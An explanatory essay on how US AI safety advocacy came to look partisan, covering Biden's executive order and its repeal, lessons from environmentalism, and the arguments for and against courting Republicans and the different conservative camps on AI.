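# Building AI safety credibility with US Republicans and conservatives

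## Why did AI safety come to look like a Democratic cause?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press for policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as its use in biological attacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. In the United States, they worked for years with officials, congressional staff and think tanks, mostly out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game". After the 2024 election, some of them concluded that their field looked too close to the Democratic Party and argued that it should build lasting relationships with Republican lawmakers and conservative institutions.

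These advocates ask government for different things, but some requests recur. They want the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to test those models for dangerous abilities, report the results and guard the models against theft. They also want public money for alignment, the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some want the government to slow or halt AI development.

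Lasting rules of this kind need a law, and in practice a law needs support from both parties. A bill passes the Senate by simple majority, but a minority can block the final vote by keeping debate open. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. This requirement applies to ordinary regulation, though not to certain budget bills. A president can act alone by issuing an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it the same way. In environmental policy, executive action swung with each change of party in the White House, according to *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* by the research group AI Impacts.

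### A field with few conservatives

Many AI safety advocates and funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Few of its members call themselves conservative. People in the field usually cite a figure from AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the firm's November 2024 post about its approaches to Republican lawmakers, said that over 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in its surveys identified as "everything-other-than-conservative".

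AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on modest samples of about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. The firm recruited nearly all of them through posts on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered a $40 donation for each eligible response. Two of the effective altruists and four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative, about 1.6% of all respondents.

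"Not conservative" is a much wider category than "Democrat". About 80% of the effective altruists placed themselves on the progressive side, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did, and many respondents wrote in their own labels. The respondents were also self-selected, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the effective altruism movement's own 2019 survey also found few conservatives. About 77% of members living in the United States placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 13% called themselves libertarian and a little over 3% chose the right or centre-right. A field with that makeup has few people who grew up among Republicans, worked for them or could call a Republican office and expect a friendly answer.

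### The Biden administration and its executive order

Under President Biden, several people from this network entered government or advised it. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help develop AI policy. Almost all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and in 2016 he had announced $20 million in spending to help defeat Donald Trump.

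These ties made it easy for Republicans to find a link between AI safety, Democratic officials and a Democratic donor, but they don't prove that donors set policy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and his best-known work, a restriction on selling advanced chips to China, was not a particularly left-wing policy.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, dealt with both catastrophic risk and civil rights. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents certain powers over industry, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks) to share safety test results with the government. This requirement was close to what AI safety advocates wanted. Defense One (2024) reported that the order also led to guidance on the government's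 own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

That mixture added to confusion over the word "safety". AI ethics researchers studied harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, while AI safety advocates worried mainly about disasters from more capable ones. The two camps often treated each other as rivals, but outsiders had little reason to distinguish them. Vice President Kamala Harris deliberately combined their concerns in speeches around the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, counting disinformation and harm to vulnerable groups among AI's threats. On the right, Elon Musk was warning against "woke AI", meaning AI with liberal biases. AE Studio complained in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that the left conflated existential risk with bias, while the right risked dismissing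 all safety work as "woke AI" posturing.

The confusion extended to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of defence work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called the reports on safety tests the most alarming part of the order and wrote that they would show how well a model met the government's "woke AI 'safety' standards". Cruz demanded an account of RAND's part in drafting the order and noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a year for work on AI risk. A RAND spokesperson had described the institute's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Cruz cited press reports of substantial written drafts. He was writing as an opponent, weeks before an election, and he based his charge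 of censorship on the administration's dealings with social media companies, not on any effect of the safety tests.

Trump promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where, according to The Washington Times (2024), he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican Party added the repeal to its platform in July 2024, calling the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Fortune (2025) reported that agencies immediately froze their work under the order. Trump signed a replacement later that week, but the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called it a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

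### How an issue comes to belong to a party

Political scientists have studied this kind of sequence on other issues. Partisan coding, the process by which voters and politicians come to see an issue as belonging to one party, can start without any disagreement about the facts. When one party's leaders act on a problem under their own names, the other party's leaders have a reason to attack the action, whatever they thought of the problem, because its success would help their rivals. Voters learn both positions from the news. Few voters have time to study a technical subject, so they use their party's position as a shortcut, a habit that *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes as easy to follow mechanically and often unreliable. Once voters have divided along party lines, politicians who break with their party lose support, and the positions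 become harder to change.

A signal from the opposing party may be enough to turn voters against a cause. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) compared scepticism about climate science in nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage over time. Statements by party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Polls over time cannot establish causation, so they added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They concluded that Republican voters had partly been reacting against Democratic leaders.

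Leaders do not have this power over every belief. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical of climate change, but following the news had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. Leaders seem to have the most influence where people don't already have a settled conviction. AI risk was new to most voters in 2023, which would make it more like climate change than evolution.

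### The environmental precedent

AI safety advocates most often compare their cause to environmentalism, largely because of Jeffrey Heninger's work for AI Impacts. His report *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* shows that support for environmental spending rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats during the 1980s, and that the gap between them had closed by the end of the decade. By 2021, a comparable Gallup poll question showed a gap of over 50 percentage points. In a survey of 17 rich countries that year, seven had no significant divide between left and right on climate, and the American divide was almost twice as wide as any other.

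AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* attributes the partisan split over environmentalism mainly to political alliances. Environmentalists and climate scientists grew close to congressional Democrats, above all Al Gore, and did not seriously look for a Republican ally of similar standing. In 1989, coal, oil and manufacturing companies founded a lobby against climate policy, and it gained partners in conservative think tanks. Small-government ideology does not explain the split, since Ronald Reagan held that ideology and still backed an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously.

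Two defeats then widened the split. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, added many exemptions to win votes, and still had to abandon it. Republicans took the House the next year. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, which did exempt them, but never submitted it for ratification. Surveys before and after the public debate on Kyoto found almost no change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

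Writers disagree about how much of this the movement could have prevented. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* objects that Heninger offers little evidence that environmentalists' choices caused the split, and jokes that he seems to expect them to have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The reviewer theorizes instead that a clash between environmentalists and fossil fuel companies was bound to divide the parties once policies threatened the companies' profits. The existence of countries without a partisan divide counts against this theory, though the reviewer doubts that they tell us much about the United States. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the origins of climate denial, Merkley and Stecula argued that industry's misinformation campaign had little direct effect on the public, and again pointed to cues from Democratic leaders.

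The comparison with AI is loose. Fossil fuel companies fought climate policy almost from the start, but several leading AI companies openly acknowledged catastrophic risk, and Cruz complained in 2024 that the executive order protected big AI companies from competition. Environmentalism also took more than a decade to divide the parties, while the AI order was repealed little over a year after it was issued.

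AI safety had become much more partisan among national politicians than among voters or local officials. A 2025 poll from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other*, found that about two in five Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good, with no large difference between the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were less willing than Democratic ones to regulate AI in both 2022 and 2023, but that the two groups expected similar effects from the technology. There were also signs that the gap on regulation was narrowing, and a majority of the Republican officials had come to support regulation.

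### Warnings, and a dispute over blame

People in the field had anticipated this. In 2019, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether to support Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination who took AI risk seriously. One warned that AI safety might become an ordinary partisan dispute, and that nobody yet had a policy that justified the risk. Another replied that partisan campaigns had produced plenty of major policies, and that bipartisan ideas were easier to ignore. In another early post, a Forum user argued that the movement needed thoughtful Republicans, since Republicans could expect to hold the presidency about half the time and presidents appoint the top officials in every department. The same user guessed that under 2% of active members were Republicans. In 2024, before the election, Heninger's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*,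 published by AI Impacts, recommended making alliances in both parties. He cautioned that relying on one case study was risky.

After the repeal, people argued about whether advocates had brought it on themselves. One advocate who had spent those years talking to congressional staff thought it was careless to back an executive order, because executive orders have no co-sponsors from the other party. In his view, the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that its model looked dangerous and release it anyway. He thought advocates had used up goodwill in Congress that they would need later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already made a similar point about procedure in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He called the Republican promise to repeal the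 order an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to "go at it alone". Thierer had other reasons to dislike the order, so procedure may not have been his main objection.

Others in the field answered that Republicans at least weakly opposed almost anything Biden supported, so being more courteous to them would have changed little. They also defended Biden's executive order on its merits, arguing that few people expected Congress to act soon and that a company that has to report bad test results has a reason to avoid them.

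Neither side can test whether a Republican co-sponsor in 2023 would have made a difference. But the surveys of local officials rule out the simplest version of the charge against advocates, because Republicans were already less supportive of AI regulation in 2022, a year before the order. The reaction of Trump and Cruz fits either account. Both attacked the order as Biden's and on free speech grounds, though speech was never the advocates' main concern. A bill with Republican sponsors would have been harder to attack in those terms, but it might never have reached a vote.

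## What is the case for working with Republicans, and what are the objections?

The case for working with Republicans has four premises: they would govern during a critical period for AI, lasting law needs both parties, conservative values support caution, and conservatives listen to people they trust. AE Studio made much of this case in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.

### The four premises

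AE Studio wrote in a post that Trump and his party would hold broad power during a period that would "almost certainly" be critical for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. One reader found "almost certainly" too confident. The firm replied that it expected developments during Trump's term to prove critical to AGI, but was not predicting that AGI would arrive before he left office.

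Republicans will have had full control for only two of those years. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Republicans have lost the power to decide what Congress votes on, but the premise about lasting law still holds because they can block almost any ordinary law. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republican senators to end debate on an AI bill. They would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

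AE Studio argued that preventing human extinction and preserving what earlier generations built are conservative aims in the most basic sense. The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes the idea further in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*. He compares the future human economy to a small country that opens its borders to money, goods and companies from a much larger one. The small country gets richer at first but gradually loses control of its affairs. Ngo expects companies run by AI to have the same effect on people everywhere, so he thinks trade barriers will start to look wiser. He also points out that a fully automated country could flourish without benefiting its residents, which is a reason to prefer leaders who put their own citizens first.

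People who share values can still disagree about how likely the danger is. In a reply to AE Studio's post, a self-described moderate who votes for conservatives and doubts predictions of AI catastrophe agreed that conservatives would oppose an AI takeover. But the reader said that they consider one incredibly unlikely and have learned to tune out exaggerated warnings, such as claims that global warming will kill everyone. Nuclear weapons, the reader argued, frightened people because they had seen what the weapons could do. The reader also suspected that "alignment" in practice meant aligning AI with the left-leaning companies that build it, and asked why a conservative should want that.

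The same reader agreed with the premise about trust, because people suspect a hidden agenda when a political opponent argues with them. AE Studio reported that Republican policymakers were receptive when the firm approached them "as authentically in-group". That fits the research on party cues, but the firm's only evidence was its own impressions. It did not compare its results with anyone else's or name any lawmaker who had acted on its advice.

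### Teaching first, asking later

In the months before the election, AE Studio's staff met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. According to their post, they consistently began by explaining that developers do not understand much of what happens inside their models, and that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. They then gave examples of weak security at leading AI companies and raised concerns about Chinese theft of American technology. By their account, this combination made the matter urgent to people who had never heard of alignment.

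The staff waited until listeners had absorbed all this before making their own proposals. By their account, policymakers then began suggesting measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested AI models, and AGI planning at the Pentagon. When policymakers asked how to solve alignment, the staff proposed a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They wanted it to fund "neglected approaches", meaning unusual ideas that existing funders overlook.

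AE Studio disclosed in a footnote that it does this kind of research itself. For that reason, it was at first reluctant to promote such work in Washington, but it followed advice to be more direct. The proposal may still be good, but the firm stood to gain from it and supplied the only evidence that conservatives liked it.

AE Studio's pitch to Republicans asked very little of AI companies. The firm said that a conservative approach did not require slowing progress, and it preferred light regulation. One reader of the post objected that the firm had given no valid argument that progress need not slow, that slowing down was probably necessary, and that lawmakers should hear hard truths as well as convenient ones. Another reader liked the plan but worried that Congress might fund a Manhattan Project for safety whose director turned out to be more hawkish than expected, and that the project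 would then mostly make AI more powerful.

### Can alignment pay for itself?

AE Studio could promise safety without a slowdown because it believed that alignment often makes AI more useful. The "alignment tax" is what developers give up to make a system safe. The firm expected a Republican government to refuse any significant alignment tax, so it looked for safety methods that also improve performance, which it called a "negative" tax.

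AE Studio's follow-up from early 2025, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, gives the evidence. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made better products. The essay lists ten further studies, including one in which a small model corrected a larger one's answers. It compares alignment to the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders first dismissed as impractical and air forces later bought because it fought well. AE Studio wanted the government to offer grants, computing credits and preference in contracts to companies that used the best alignment methods, without penalising those that did not. It also wanted data centres on federal land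 to reserve some of their computing power for alignment research.

The critic who objected to the firm's promise on speed also had two objections to this claim. One is that the alignment tax cannot be negative by definition. The tax is A − C, where C is the cost of the cheapest system with a given level of ability and A is the cost of the cheapest aligned system with that ability. Every aligned system is also one of the systems considered in finding C, so A cannot be lower than C. AE Studio's claim makes sense only as a comparison with what companies do now, since they may have overlooked a method that is both safer and cheaper.

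The other objection matters more for catastrophic risk. Training can make today's models better at doing what people want, which is useful, but a far more capable system could already work out what people wanted and might not act accordingly. Most of AE Studio's ten examples concern ability, and several report higher scores in mathematics or planning, which many researchers would not call safety work. AE Studio conceded that some alignment techniques would not pay for themselves, and a policy built on voluntary incentives gives companies no reason to adopt those. The critic also thought the firm had underestimated Republicans, and offered odds of ten to one that they would accept a real sacrifice for safety before anyone found a method that worked on dangerous systems without one.

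### Faith, family and nation

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative, made a very different appeal to the right in September 2025. He spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism Conference, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included senators and senior Trump officials. In the talk, which he published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

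Miller estimated the risk of extinction at well above 50%, but he had found many listeners oddly unconcerned by it. He therefore spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the secular values of San Francisco. AI workers would cross the country's "digital borders" by the billions, take every job and never assimilate, and husbands would no longer support their families. People who grew used to AI companions would find no human worth marrying, and developers would worship their creation as a god.

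An advocate could not easily make both AE Studio's pitch and Miller's to the same senator. AE Studio had offered Republicans a research programme that would strengthen American industry, and hoped technology investors such as Marc Andreessen might help pay for it. Miller wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide. He called for a campaign to label it evil and to ostracise the people building it as traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith".

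### Would it drive Democrats away?

The researcher Kaj Sotala had expected to support Miller's attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but commented below Miller's text that much of the talk demonised people instead. Miller's targets included the "rationalists", the community around LessWrong that produced much AI safety research. Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that his side's main power was moral stigma. He added that technical safety work often made reckless companies look responsible.

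Sotala worried more that liberals who had no opinion on AI yet might decide to support it if they heard conservatives attack it as a leftist, globalist project. Miller replied that he wanted to avoid making AI a partisan issue, and that advocates should appeal to each audience's existing concerns, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and inequality for liberals. Sotala didn't object to this, but he thought Miller could have discussed marriage without caricaturing liberals, for instance by telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about people falling in love with chatbots.

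Tailored messages also reach other audiences, and a speech that calls AI developers "our political enemies," as Miller's did, is hard to keep inside one party. The Verge quoted from his talk within days, and its readers included people he would have addressed differently.

A reader of AE Studio's post went further than Sotala and argued that any mention of party or ideology would polarise AI safety, however good the intentions. AE Studio replied that AI safety was already becoming partisan, and that staying silent about politics would not prevent this.

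In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) doubts that partisan support does much damage to a popular issue. He argues that Trump retreated on tariffs because they were unpopular, even though the criticism was intensely partisan. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. These are a few hand-picked cases, and the climate research suggests the opposite. Both could be right if party cues matter most before people have made up their minds. In that case, Lovely's advice would have been risky in 2023 and would become safer as voters formed their own views of AI.

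### The cost of visible opportunism

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in 2025 that a sudden change of language would convince nobody. *The Real Sycophancy Problem* describes organisations that had favoured regulation for years and then began to promise American supremacy. Some labelled a project "America First" merely because it took place in the United States. Political staff easily recognise such moves, and an organisation that had seemed a neutral expert then looks like a clumsy political actor, since few people in the field had worked in party politics or knew anyone who could vouch for them.

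Winning Republicans' trust also carries a risk, because they will trust a new ally only if it sacrifices something for the alliance, usually its standing with Democrats. Leicht expected Democrats to define their technology policy in opposition to Trump's and to reverse what he had done, as Trump had done to Biden. He thought the most likely outcome was also the worst one, in which advocates fail to persuade Republicans but still sound so right-wing that Democrats reject them too. He also thought Republicans were fairly likely to lose the midterm elections, which they did. Organisations that moved sharply to the right in 2025 now have to work with a Democratic Congress.

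Leicht did not object to working with Republicans where the agreement was real, and he named competition with China, the dangers of overregulation and the effect of AI on American workers. But he listed extensive oversight of frontier AI companies and less adversarial treaties with China as poor fits, and these are among the things many AI safety advocates want most. A group that gains access to Republican offices by talking about other subjects may therefore find its central requests no easier to make.

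One reply to Leicht is that goodwill among Democrats in 2029 will matter little if AI becomes powerful enough within a few years to determine the future. Leicht thought such an abrupt takeoff unlikely, but accepted that anyone who expected it might reasonably dismiss most of his argument. AE Studio had already told advocates not to fake allegiance. It differed from Leicht mainly in thinking that more organisations could approach Republicans sincerely, and it wanted others to copy its work widely.

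### Does talk of beating China speed up a race?

In its post, AE Studio told Republicans that winning against China meant leading in both capability and safety, because an AI nobody controlled would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. The risk is that officials adopt the goal of winning and ignore safety. Leicht saw this in the Trump administration's decision to scrap Biden's limits on exporting advanced chips, which allowed large sales to the Middle East. Most AI policy groups opposed the decision, but officials defended it with language about winning the AI race, which those groups had helped spread. Leicht cautioned against exaggerating the groups' influence, and the administration also had commercial reasons for the decision.

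Some of AE Studio's readers argued that hawkish language need not rule out an agreement. They cited Ronald Reagan, who negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and said American leaders of either party sign treaties that serve the national interest and allow inspection. Another reader doubted the comparison because Reagan dealt with a rival that was liberalising and close to collapse.

Miller rejected the idea of a race altogether. In an ordinary arms race, each country does best by building the weapon while its rival holds back, so neither trusts the other to stop. Miller argued that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, so a country would gain nothing by being the only one to build it. If both governments understood this, neither would want to cheat on a ban. His argument holds if they share his certainty, but a government that thought disaster was only possible might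 still gamble, especially if it feared that its rival would. AE Studio's pitch encourages that gamble by presenting controllable superintelligence as a prize that America can win.

### Are these the right allies?

Miller's audience belonged mostly to the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and put workers, families, religion and local control first. Sceptics point out that these people often lose arguments inside their own party. The tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials who want fast AI development with little regulation, has more money and closer ties to the White House. Critics on LessWrong also said that much of what national conservatives want, such as protecting particular jobs from automation, would do little about loss of control over AI. They saw national conservatives as useful only as tie-breakers in single campaigns. But a handful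 of populist senators could supply the Republican votes that Democrats lack.

Others would rather ally with the left. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay about political discipline, argued that the left already wanted to restrain AI, while the right mostly talked about industry and war. The commenter thought many safety-minded people had joined AI companies and contributed to the race, instead of opposing it from outside, because they disliked the left. The essay's author replied that much of the left believed AI was a scam that did not work, which contradicts the reason for worrying about it. The author considered Sanders an exception, but said many others cared mainly about present harms such as deepfakes.

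A former campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor of New York, makes the case for working with the left in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026). The argument is that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it, and that the populist left and the labour movement have the most practice in such fights. This describes well the opposition that strict rules would face, but is less helpful for finding Republican votes, though the populist left and right share a hostility to corporate power. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon were to appear at the same event, with a former Anthropic researcher.

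*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates should not take sides on anything except AI. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, warns Congress about it, and also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. AI safety cannot avoid politics, since it asks governments for treaties and limits on computing power, but its advocates can keep quiet about housing and the Middle East. The essay proposes that safety organisations take no positions outside AI, that public figures in the field keep their other causes private, and that the movement seek champions in both parties.

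Some readers replied that advocates often see these causes as one problem, a general failure of societies to coordinate. Another cited Richard Stallman, a software activist who comments on all sorts of issues and still leaves no doubt that he takes climate change seriously. The author thought Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause by commenting so widely.

The rule is hard to apply because the essay also says that each side needs its own reason to care about AI. For Miller's audience, those reasons were marriage, immigration and faith, and a speaker who mentions them to explain why AI matters is also taking a side on other issues.

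### Backing conservatives without posing as one

Several of these objections apply mainly to people who pretend to share conservatives' views. Leicht warned against this pretense, which deceives listeners or, if they notice it, fails. In its post, AE Studio called for more "genuine conservatives" to brief lawmakers, rather than people "kinda pretending to be", and in its 2025 follow-up it asked others in the field to treat "us conservatives" as equal partners. A progressive can also explain chip smuggling to a Republican office without claiming to share its politics.

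By 2026 some organisations were backing conservatives openly. Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Conservatives also led their own groups. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the "America First AI Policy" of one such group, Humans First. Export controls are familiar to AI safety advocates, but visa restrictions are not, and some advocates would oppose them. An organisation that hires or funds real conservatives has to expect positions like this. If it asked them to stay quiet, they would lose the trust that made them worth backing.

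## Which conservatives take AI risk seriously, and which do not?

American conservatives disagree about AI more openly than about most issues, and those who want limits on it differ in their reasons. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) divides conservatives into three camps. The "Skeptics" belong mostly to the religious and populist right and see more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. They worry about American workers and families, and about the power of a small, unaccountable elite.

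INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a Japanese review of the essay, summarises the rest of the scheme. The techno-optimists, roughly the tech right, are the smallest camp. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor who led AI policy in Trump's White House. Most Republicans in Congress belong to a pro-business middle that dislikes regulation but accepts small concessions, such as making data centres pay for their own electricity. Nicastro gives Ted Cruz as an example.

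These camps group people by how eager they are for AI, so people in the same camp can fear different things. A senator who thinks chatbots endanger children and a senator who thinks AI could end humanity are both Skeptics, but only the second senator's concern is a reason to test models for loss of control.

### Children, jobs and the technology companies

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his politics. In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), he said that talking to parents and reading what chatbots had written to their children convinced him that Congress had to act. He also objected to data centres raising electricity bills and to chatbots challenging people's religious beliefs.

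Hawley's bills address a wider range of issues. In late 2025 he introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, written with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, including the risk that they escape human control. This bill is close to what AI safety advocates want, though the reasons Hawley gave Axios were about children, household bills and faith.

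Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also talks mainly about protecting people from existing products. In 2025 she helped defeat a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. But she does not object to a federal law or order that overrides state laws (preemption) if the federal rules are good enough. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that she discussed her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act with the White House and said it would codify the president's agenda. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care towards minors, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think*.

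Several Republican governors opposed preemption because they wanted to keep their own powers. When the administration tried to attach it to a defence bill in November 2025, Ron DeSantis of Florida called the move "an insult to voters", and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Washington to "protect our kids and communities" (Fortune reported both). Sanders had already led a letter from 17 Republican governors that endorsed both "American AI dominance" and states' rights. DeSantis went further than most by proposing state limits on data centres and parental controls over chatbots. Nicastro also counts Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, who belongs to the party's establishment rather than its populist wing, as a Skeptic.

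After the Trump administration opposed an AI bill in Utah, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to QOSHE's *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026). Other Republican legislators kept quiet, and Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) found some in several states who wanted to pass bills on children, jobs and privacy but feared angering the White House.

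Steve Bannon is mostly worried about the tech industry's power. He objected to the moratorium because "you just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade", and in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* he said the White House technology office was captive to the "Broligarchs". His campaign also appeals to workers who fear for their jobs. Unlike most populists, he has given a platform to people who fear AI will do much worse than cause unemployment, especially Joe Allen, who works on his podcast.

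### Human dignity

Allen's main objection to AI is religious. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. He thinks developers are making "a de facto God" and that this should disturb even an atheist. Geoffrey Miller made a similar appeal at the National Conservatism Conference. Passing a safety test would not satisfy someone who holds this view, because they would still consider a superintelligence blasphemous even if it obeyed its makers perfectly.

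Other believers want much less. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down, and asked people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. One of them, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, told Woolf he worried about AI replacing critical thought. He lets his students use it for an outline but not a manuscript. AI safety advocates can fairly cite the letter as evidence that religious conservatives want caution, but not as support for a pause.

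Brendan Steinhauser tries to connect these concerns to catastrophic risk. He was a conservative campaign strategist for many years before he became chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants safeguards on the technology. He thinks the worry on the right is about "man's place in the cosmos", meaning that God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. His colleague Peyton Hornberger told Woolf that the wider movement of AI sceptics worries mainly about immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises, and existential threats.

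Steinhauser also appeals to party loyalty. When Trump pushed for preemption in late 2025, Steinhauser told the Daily Herald that the president was listening to a "small cabal of tech bros" and that "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this." Few people from effective altruism could have made that argument credibly.

### China, chips and cyberattack

Republicans who specialise in national security often worry about what a rival could do with American technology. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to make exported AI chips reveal their location, which would help officials catch smugglers. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed that chipmakers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. AI safety advocates often support such measures because they would slow a competitor and make computing power easier to track, though neither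 bill would require American companies to test their models.

Mark Beall is concerned about both competition with China and losing control of AI. He is president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, and previously directed AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon. In testimony to the House committee on competition with China in June 2025, he treated losing control of superintelligence as a security threat in its own right. That makes him closer to AI safety advocates than to most China hawks, who mainly fear that America will lose the AI race to China.

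Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina holds a more common position. He sees no need to slow down, "because China's not slowing down", but he wants companies to focus their engineering on safety. AE Studio proposed nearly the same approach to Republicans in 2024. Budd's position leaves open what he would do if a company's engineers could not make a model safe in time.

Libertarian Republicans worry about surveillance, including by their own government. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hoped to work with them because the two factions had cooperated on surveillance issues before. Such an alliance could restrict how officials use AI, but it might also oppose the federal monitoring of AI companies that many safety proposals require.

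### The case against regulation

The tech right has a serious argument against strict AI rules, based largely on ordinary conservative economics. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and reports over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up cannot. Strict rules may therefore protect the companies they are supposed to control. Different rules in 50 states would multiply the cost. The public would also wait longer for new medicines, cheaper services and higher wages. American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a slowdown in the US could let them take the lead.

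*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes these beliefs to the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the group opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain "global AI superiority". It wants safeguards to be set in one national standard. The conservative economist EJ Antoni argues in *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) that regulation would benefit incumbents, whom he calls "big tech oligarchs".

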